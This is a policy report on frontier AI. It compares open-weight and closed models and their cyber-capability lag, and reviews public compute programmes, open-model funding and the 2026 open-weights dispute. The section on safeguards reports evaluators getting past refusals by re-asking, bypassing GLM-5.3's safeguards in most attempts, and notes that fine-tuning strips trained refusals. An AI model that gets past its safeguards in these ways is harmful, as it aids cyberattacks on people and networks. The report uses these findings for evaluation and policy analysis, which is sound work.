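# Policy tools for open and closed frontier AI: public compute, independent evaluation, defensive tools and capability thresholds

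## Open and closed frontier models, and what governments are asked to do

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most of the leading ones, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. Companies and researchers are asking governments to give researchers computing power, pay for tests that developers do not control, fund tools for defenders, and attach legal duties to models that reach a dangerous level of capability. How well these measures work depends a good deal on whether someone can still correct or withdraw a model after its release.

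### What a developer releases

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made of simple, connected processing units arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength, and anyone who has the file of weights has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026).

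Training sets those numbers. The network makes a prediction about a piece of text or an image, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This computing power is usually called compute and is measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Few organisations other than the largest companies can pay for that much.

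Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on scans to make it better at radiology. Developers use the same method to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals. Distillation is fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues cite work that produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Since distillation needs only the stronger model's outputs, competitors can copy some of a closed model's ability by using its ordinary service.

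Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm. Some are built into the weights, such as trained refusals or the absence of dangerous material from the training data. Others run on the developer's servers, such as filters that block harmful questions or answers, account monitoring, and bans. People who download the weights do not get the server-side safeguards with them.

The term open-weight also requires less disclosure than open source. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot see how the developer made them.

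### What the developer can still do afterwards

The developer of a closed model sees the requests users send. If a customer starts using the model to break into computer networks, the company can close the account, filter out that kind of request, retrain the model, or withdraw it for everyone. In June 2026 the US government abruptly had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn, RTHK reported. All these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though research they cite suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

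The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that publishing the weights ends these options permanently. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored on private machines. The developer can release an improved version, but users can keep running the old one. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can monitor those customers. They will handle much of the use, because the largest models need specialised hardware, but a determined attacker can still go elsewhere.

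Test results suggest that the safeguards built into model weights are weak. When AISI gave cyberattack tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it sometimes refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a stake in that comparison, but government testers had found much the same with Kimi K3, another Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, reported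 that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

An open-weight developer that wants lasting protection therefore has to build it in before release. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried this in October with the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by cutting hacking data from its training set before releasing the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found the model about as good at simulated network attacks as a leading closed model from June. The cut may have had some effect, since a version trained on the full data might have scored higher.

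Users want open weights in large part for this same permanence. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or retire the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, is impossible without the weights.

### How far apart the two kinds are

On most measures, the best open-weight models match what the best closed models could do several months earlier. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber capability, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

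The two ends of the estimate come from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or reverse-engineering software. They range in difficulty from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with over ten years' experience, and a model gets five attempts at each. On these tasks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking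 skill or long-term planning ability.

Others have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the group's separate index for cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in general capability by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

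| Measured by | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights in November |
| Barry | Index of cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
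| Epoch AI | Index of general capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Index of general capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Index of general capability | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |

These figures agree fairly well for measurements made in such different ways, but they only compare models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, so the gap between open models and the best model in existence is probably larger. However, AISI probably overstated the gap it measured, because it made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability. It thinks its July tests slightly underestimated them.

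A lag of a few months can also mean a wide difference in ability. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. Yet it finished the simulated attack in one run out of ten, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside. AISI found that the lag had broadly held by December, but the models that anyone can download had become more capable.

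The lag between closed and open models matters for every tool that governments might use. It gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similarly strong model without the safeguards. Evaluators can test today's closed models to forecast roughly what open ones will do months later. Researchers who need to examine a model's internals must use one that is some months behind the frontier, unless a closed developer gives them access. A legal duty to guard a dangerous ability in closed models may hold that ability back for only about half a year if a developer in another country then releases an open-weight model that has it. Such developers are currently mostly in China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family among the most capable open-weight models.

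### The dispute of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 made this a public dispute. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, promised the weights by 27 July, and said it came close to Anthropic's Fable. Its prices were well below those of the American models it challenged, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within three days Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Free weights make more sense for a company short of capacity, because others can run the model for customers it cannot serve. The Trump administration was weighing measures including sanctions on Chinese labs suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.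 There was also talk of barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared training assets (datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks), avoid premature restrictions on open models, and distinguish ordinary distillation from misappropriation in law. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect.

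The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the security company CrowdStrike, the investor Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Many of them gain when models are cheap, because a free model lowers a software company's costs and gives the model's users a reason to buy Nvidia's chips or Dell's servers. The closed-model developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that they stood to gain most from a crackdown. But OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, so commercial interest did not fully predict who would sign. By 2 August the list had 235 companies, according to Willison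 (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and Anthropic still had not signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would miss the point, Amodei argued, because the people who would misuse a model for cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The reply proposed three other measures:

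- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which Amodei holds cannot build stronger models than the US without them.
- Act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have.
- Require safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

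Axios reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield the company from competition but denied that this was the aim. Chip controls and limits on distillation, which Anthropic does support, would also help it by slowing the Chinese developers who undercut its prices. That benefit does not make the measures wrong, but it is a reason to examine the evidence for them closely.

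Both sides oppose a ban, accept that nobody can recall released weights, and say that open models widen access and competition. Both would deal with improper distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules. They disagree about who benefits when a dangerous ability becomes widely available. The signatories expect defenders to gain, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to. His worrying example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but a vaccination campaign takes years.

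They also differ over when evidence of harm is needed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. The timing matters more for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers harm after release cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act. Testing before release still leaves open how to respond to a worrying result. One approach is to consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that a series of small increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

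Washington debated a ban and declined it, according to Mozilla, itself a signatory. The federal review of frontier models leaves open-weight ones out, and Executive Order 14409, which set up classified capability testing in June, relies on developers to offer early access voluntarily. The requests that remain fall under four tools:

- Public compute and shared research infrastructure would let people outside the large companies train and study advanced models, if governments can supply enough of it to matter and get it to those who need it.
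- Independent evaluation means paying for tests whose results the developer does not control, and it has to be shown that testers can get deep enough access, early enough, to find what matters.
- Funding for defensive tools helps people find and repair weaknesses in software and other systems, but can they finish the repairs before attackers have models of the same strength?
- Capability thresholds attach legal duties to what a model can do, so someone must be able to prove that a model has crossed the line, and lawmakers must decide what a duty can require once the weights are public.

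## Public computing power for researchers

Companies produced more than 90% of the notable advanced models that Stanford University tracked for 2025, as Klosowski notes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026). Many university researchers have the skills to study such models but lack the chips. Several governments therefore provide them with computing time. The US mostly pools machines and credits that other organisations supply, while the UK buys its own supercomputers and the EU plans to buy time in data centres that private consortia will build.

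### How the American programme works

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, leads it with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The agencies offer time on supercomputers they already support. The private partners, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, offer cloud computing, software and credits for using their models.

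With this mixture researchers can study both kinds of model, running open-weight ones on the public machines and spending credits on closed ones.

The public machines offer modest computing power. In January 2026 the federally supported sites had 1,360 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor that is still a common basis for comparison, according to Dahan, Michael and colleagues' *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026). Texas had 608 of them and four other sites had the rest. Many of the sites' other chips were much older, including 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. NAIRR also shares some of these machines with another NSF programme that allocates time on them.

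Anyone doing AI research at an eligible organisation in the US can apply, and for most machines citizenship does not matter. Companies are sometimes eligible. An application goes through these steps:

1. The team writes a proposal of up to three pages. It explains the research, shows how the team calculated the computing time it needs, and gives evidence that its members are ready to start.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal in a monthly round. They look at the fit with NAIRR's focus areas, the method, the team's experience and whether it really needs the resource.
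3. A committee matches the approved proposals to machines or credits. Every supplier has a representative on it, and it may reduce the amount or offer a different machine.
4. The team hears the result within three months and gets access one to three weeks later.
5. The team has up to 12 months to use its allocation. It must report its progress and make its results openly available.

Newcomers can request a smaller start-up allocation on a single resource for up to three months and use it to measure how much computing their full project would need. Reviewers respond within two weeks.

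That measurement matters because many proposals fail because of their arithmetic. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows what reviewers want. One team planned 200 training runs and had measured each at about 500 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It split the work between two machines, requesting 50,000 chip-hours on one and 25,000 on the other, and the presenters rated the request excellent. Another team requested 18,000 hours on computers with four A100s each, or 72,000 chip-hours, but didn't explain why it needed so much more than the 1,000 to 2,000 used in the earlier experiments it cited.

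A successful request is small by industry standards. Fifty thousand chip-hours is enough to run about six chips for a year. Some teams don't need chips. One group that ran a public data website asked for $16,000 of OpenAI credits, enough to answer questions from about a million visitors a month for a year.

Donated resources are useful but unreliable. Amazon's and Google's clouds and Nvidia's DGX Cloud were all "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed them that way four months later. Other donors stayed, including Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company. It describes its gift of one million H100 hours, enough to run about 114 chips for a year, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

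Researchers who rely on credits for closed models can also lose access to the model itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June because a US export directive required licences for foreign users, and the company could not quickly separate them from American ones. Any study that relied on those models would have had to stop, while a study of downloaded weights could have continued.

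The matching committee is also awkward for research that criticises a donor. A team can ask to keep its proposal hidden from the private partners only if it wants government machines alone. If it needs a developer's credits to look for faults in that developer's model, the company may learn of the study before it begins.

### What the $35 million award pays for

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going and in September announced a permanent operations centre. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center was awarded $35 million over five years and will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

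The money pays for staff, software and services. The centre will coordinate the suppliers, connect datasets and models to the computing, train and support users, and build a single website where researchers can find and request these resources. It will also set up a forum where users elect their own chair and board.

NSF's terms bar the centre from spending the award on the machines researchers use, its own research, or competitions to choose new resources. Agencies and companies therefore still have to supply the computing time, data and model access. If they supply less, the centre can help researchers find what is left but cannot buy replacements.

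The centre takes over gradually. It has a year to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for handling applications and user support, which separate teams run for now. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five if the centre does well and money is available.

Spending on coordination first makes some sense. NAIRR offers many kinds of machine, each with its own software and rules, and a biologist may need help using them more than additional chips. But coordination does not add computing power. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs to widen access to computing and data through local partnerships. Universities could also lend time on idle machines. Klosowski points out that the lender pays for the electricity and staff, and will soon lose interest unless it gets computing time,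 access to the resulting model or a share of the funding in return.

A research team can do little with a computing allocation if it loses the grant that pays its staff, and NSF has been less dependable with grants than with computing time. Government Executive reports that NSF has cancelled many grants since April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes and on other AI topics.

### How many chips the same money would run

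If NSF had spent the $35 million on renting chips instead, it would have had $7 million a year. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year, and then by the hourly price of a chip, gives the number of chips it could have kept running. Rental prices vary by chip and contract, so the table uses three illustrative round prices. The last column shows how long a cluster of 100,000 similar chips would take to use the same number of chip-hours as NSF's chips would in a year.

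| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours a year | Chips running all year | Time for 100,000 chips to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.5 million | 400 | 35 hours |
| $3 | 2.3 million | 266 | 23 hours |
| $4 | 1.75 million | 200 | 18 hours |

Buying chips leads to an estimate of the same order of magnitude. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips, or about £41,000 per chip, including its share of the facility. At that price, and at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the whole $35 million would buy roughly 640 chips, leaving nothing for electricity or staff.

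A frontier training run on 100,000 chips for 60 days would take 144 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $288 million, which would take about 41 years to pay for at $7 million a year.

The gap is also growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind them. They conclude that most countries can realistically control where models run and what data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

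Studying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 H100s. An allocation of 50,000 H100-hours would keep those 35 chips running for about 60 days, long enough to test the model on thousands of tasks, try to get past its safeguards and examine how it works inside.

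Retraining the whole model is harder because the usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the corrections it is making as well as the model itself. A model of that size would need about 560 H100s, close to the whole of NAIRR's largest H100-class site. Researchers can use less memory by training only a small set of added weights, or by working on a smaller model. Public compute on the present scale therefore lets them test, fine-tune and study open-weight models that somebody else has paid to train.

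### How the British, European and Californian programmes differ

The programmes differ more in who owns the machines than in whom they serve.

| Programme | Size in chips | Who can apply | Public money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | 1,360 H100-class chips, plus older ones and donations | Researchers and teachers at US organisations, some companies | $35 million for the operations centre; partners supply the resources | Running; centre taking over from the pilot |
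| UK: AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, plus AMD chips in Cambridge | Universities, companies and public bodies | £250 million for the first stage, over £1 billion pledged for expansion | Running |
| EU: AI factories | Up to 25,000 each | Researchers, start-ups and other companies | €1.5 billion for the first seven | 19 in the network |
| EU: AI gigafactories | At least 75,000 or 100,000 each at full size | Researchers, companies and public authorities | Up to €10 billion | Choosing who will build them |
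| California: CalCompute | No figure in the law | For the planners to propose | No fixed sum in the law | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

#### The UK

The UK's AI Research Resource lets researchers use machines in Bristol and Cambridge for free. Its 2026 open call offered 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of what the machine can supply in a year, according to the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). Researchers could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project. The largest award would be enough to run 160 chips for a year, many times more than the NAIRR example, but five awards of that size would use most of the 8 million hours.

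Applicants review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five from a different pool, so giving low scores does not help the reviewer's own bid. Anyone who misses the review deadline is rejected automatically. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers. They allocate computing hours to the top tier first and may use a partial lottery to share the remaining hours among the middle tier. They can later pause a project's access if an urgent national need arises.

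Companies have to pay part of the cost. For a small firm's feasibility study or industrial research, free computing can cover at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. For a medium-sized firm's work closer to a finished product, the limit is 35%. These limits reduce the risk that public computing goes to work a company would have funded anyway.

The UK owns its machines, so it doesn't depend on donors, but its hardware ages. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers and Cambridge's Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Dawn had opened to users as part of the programme only in July 2025. The government has since paid £36 million for its successor, Zenith, which is six times as powerful according to *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer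 initiative with AMD and Dell* (National Technology News).

Older chips remain useful for teaching and small experiments, but a machine's fall in the rankings is a reason to buy in stages rather than spend everything on one large machine. The British government wants twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030, which means growing by about 1.8 times a year. That would greatly expand what British researchers can do, but frontier training costs are rising faster, even by the lower estimate.

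#### The EU

The EU has 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputing sites that support researchers and companies. Each can have up to 25,000 advanced chips, according to CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (2025). In July 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven much larger gigafactories. At full size, the four medium-sized ones must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalent chips and the three large ones at least 100,000, which would put them within the range of frontier training clusters.

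Private consortia will build and run these sites. The EU and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time in them and pay only once a site is ready to run (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from investors, though only about €1 billion was committed at the launch, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

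Few researchers would get computing time at the EU's AI gigafactories before the second half of 2028, even on the original schedule. That plan was to choose winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months of signing contracts, as eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reported. EuroHPC, the joint body that runs the tender, has since moved the original closing date of 12 November, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

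Critics see the plan as a subsidy for industry. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand for sites that the tender calls predominantly industrial. Much of the money will also go to American chipmakers. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, although consortia may set aside part of their purchases for European start-ups.

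Any public programme that needs leading chips will enrich the few companies that make them. Nvidia, which signed the July open letter in favour of wider access to compute, sells the chips in Isambard-AI and in most of NAIRR's machines. Governments can limit this benefit by using several suppliers, as the UK has with Nvidia in Bristol and AMD in Cambridge, and by requiring that a fixed share of computing time go to public research. This requirement matters most for the gigafactories, because a university gains nothing from a site if companies use all its hours.

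Electricity is a serious cost for a site with 100,000 chips, which needs at least 100 megawatts if each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws a kilowatt or more. The 400 chips in the $7 million example would need less than half a megawatt, so electricity use is a weak objection to programmes the size of NAIRR. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* stresses Isambard-AI's renewable electricity and high efficiency. Efficient chips do more calculations with the same power, but total consumption still rises if governments keep adding chips.

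#### California

CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still being planned, so nobody can yet compare its size or rules with those of the other programmes. Senate Bill 53 of 2025 created a group to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to propose who may use it. The group's proposals are due by 1 January 2027, but its work depends on the legislature providing money.

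### Results so far

NAIRR reached just over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. After two and a half years it had reached about 900, across all 50 states, according to Bruch, so growth has sped up. Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, the University of Bristol reports, and every call for access drew more requests than it could meet.

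The consultants London Economics found less strain in their official evaluation of the British programme. Salmon reports that they concluded capacity was sufficient during the early period they covered, but that the system was starting to hold back demand as new users arrived. Some unmet demand may also be missing from NAIRR's project count. When a good proposal needs more capacity than a machine has free, the programme moves it to another resource that can accommodate it as far as possible, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

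National estimates of demand need more caution. A report by another consultancy, Technopolis, put British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. These figures are inconsistent, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours and Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million hours a year. The 15% may instead reflect where survey respondents get their computing, and many of them already used the national facilities. The survey is better evidence of academics' reliance on those facilities, which provide just under a third of the computing they use, than of how many chips the country needs.

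It is harder to tell whether public compute leads to research that would not have happened otherwise. About two-fifths of the British programme's users told London Economics that it had led to new innovations, products or services, but they were judging their own projects and had an incentive to praise a free service. A companion report estimates that the UK's AI computing investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending, but any such estimate depends on an assumption about what researchers would have done without the money.

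A fairer test would compare teams that got computing time with similar teams that did not. The UK's lottery makes this possible because it chooses at random between some proposals that reviewers rated about equally. The government could follow both groups for a few years and count their papers, software and later grants. NSF suggests that its operations centre track patents, start-ups and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. These measures would show how widely researchers use NAIRR, but measuring its effect would also require a comparison group.

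### How much goes to safety research

Public compute can speed up AI progress as well as help people make AI safer. Both kinds of work need the same chips. Public compute programmes have shifted towards using AI for science.

In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to testing AI systems, understanding how they work, protecting them from attack and making sure they follow safety requirements. That call closed on 1 March 2024, and NSF planned a general one for the spring, according to Dillon (2024). By September 2025, the programme had six focus areas. One combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the others included automation, simulation and workforce training.

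The UK's 2026 call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Safety research had no category of its own, though reviewers marked applicants on how they would handle ethical questions. Safety projects get time on Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol lists making new AI systems safer and more secure among the supercomputer's uses. But safety projects have to compete with medical and energy projects whose benefits are easier to explain.

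A government could reserve a share of its public computing hours for safety research. Ten per cent of the British call would be 800,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 90 chips for a year. If each chip had as much memory as an H100, together they could hold two copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, so researchers could compare an altered version with the original. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for more capable models but less reason to pay outsiders to look for faults in them, so public money would probably make more difference if it were spent on finding faults.

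Officials would have to decide which projects count as safety research. A method that shows why a model makes mistakes can also help its developer build a stronger model, and applicants would learn to describe ordinary work as safety research. Officials could limit the reserved hours to specific tasks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or making safeguards harder to remove, and return any unused time to the general pool.

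NAIRR requires teams to make their results openly available, which suits most science but creates a problem for work on open-weight safeguards. A team that finds an inexpensive way to strip the safeguards from a popular model should warn its developer and other researchers, but publishing the altered weights would also make them available to attackers. A reserved share would need an exception to the openness rule for cases like this.

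## Publicly funded open models, datasets and tools

Public money spent on an allocation of chip-hours supports one team's experiments, but the same money can help many more teams if it funds something they can all reuse, such as a model published with its training data and code, a cleaned and documented dataset, or software that tests every model in the same way. The July 2026 open letter asked for such shared assets, and the US and Switzerland already fund some.

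Much of the possible saving is in the work before the final training run, when developers test different mixtures of data and settings. This exploration can take up 82% of a training effort, according to *Open by design* (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit. At that rate, a whole project costs more than five times as much as its final run. If the developer keeps the experiments private, everyone else has to pay to repeat them, including the ones that failed.

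### What a fully open model adds to the weights

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists only a handful of model families as fully open, among them Ai2's Olmo, which Lambert helped build. Some companies come close, such as Nvidia, which publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

Each item that a developer adds to the weights makes a different kind of research possible:

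| What the developer publishes | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, fine-tune it and examine how it works inside |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Find out when an ability appeared, or restart training from that point with one change |
| Training data | Look for the source of an answer, or count how often a fact appears |
| Training code and logs | Repeat the training and check the developer's account of it |
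| Evaluation software | Test other models under the same conditions |

A study of Olmo by Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, linked the model's uneven handling of logically equivalent facts to how often the names in those facts appear in its training data. Outsiders can't count those names when a developer keeps its training data secret. Ai2 says outsiders have also used its published materials to find gaps in models' medical knowledge and human writing that models had copied.

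The newest release of this kind is Olmicro, a family of five small models that Ai2 published on 30 November 2026 with 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and share one design and training recipe, so researchers can study the effect of size alone. Pretraining the smallest model took about a day on eight Nvidia B300 chips (roughly 190 chip-hours), and the largest took about a week on 128 (21,500 chip-hours). A university group could therefore repeat the smallest run several times with different data.

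Repeated training runs could also test Moonshot's idea of removing hacking data from the training set. AISI had no version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with that data to compare with the released one, but researchers can train both versions of a fully open model and measure the difference. The result would come from a much weaker model, but it would show whether the method works at that size.

Shared evaluation software can make developers' results easier to compare. Two developers can get different scores on the same test because they word the questions differently or allow different numbers of attempts. Ai2 ran Olmicro and 37 other open models through a single suite of reading, maths, coding and multiple-choice tasks. The largest Olmicro averaged 56.5, against 56.7 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which had trained on more than twice as much text. Using the same suite makes that comparison more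 trustworthy, although Ai2 wrote the suite as well as the model. A public funder could pay an organisation that doesn't develop competing models to maintain the tests.

### The Allen Institute's models

Ai2's main public award funds the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure (OMAI) project. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the five-year project. NSF's share is more than twice what it is spending on the NAIRR operations centre. Four universities, in Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Washington, are partners.

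In May 2026, Ai2 began using a new cluster of B300 chips funded by the 2025 award. Ai2 did not announce how many chips the cluster has. The whole $152 million would rent about 1,160 chips for the five years at $3 an hour each, but the project also has to pay for staff.

Research under the award has produced several models and datasets. Molmo 2, which works with images and video, came with nine new datasets, and its 8-billion-parameter version beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on important tests. Olmo Hybrid, an experimental language model, matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases.

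Ai2's flagship language model is still Olmo 3, from November 2025, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *Olmo 3* presents it as a state-of-the-art open model that users can trace back to its training data. When Lambert left the institute in 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the Olmo models were far from the frontier in performance, even among models of similar size. His judgement is probably more reliable, because he had every reason to praise his own work. He thinks the models were influential anyway, because graduate students across the field build on them.

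At least ten former Ai2 staff, including the former chief executive and the core of the Olmo team, have joined Microsoft, GeekWire reported in May. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led both Olmo and the OMAI project. Ai2's main private funder, a $3.1 billion foundation, was also switching from funding annual budgets to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models.

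The federal award therefore secured the chips but did not keep the team together. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed. Ai2 has kept publishing, but its latest language models are small. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research assistant with 4 billion parameters that Ai2 released on 1 December.

Ai2 (2026) reported that Danish researchers had adapted the institute's FlexOlmo design, which assembles a model from separately trained parts, by shrinking most of those parts so that the model runs on consumer hardware. They are using it in a national project to build open models for Danish. A second public programme has therefore used the design without having to pay for the original experiments.

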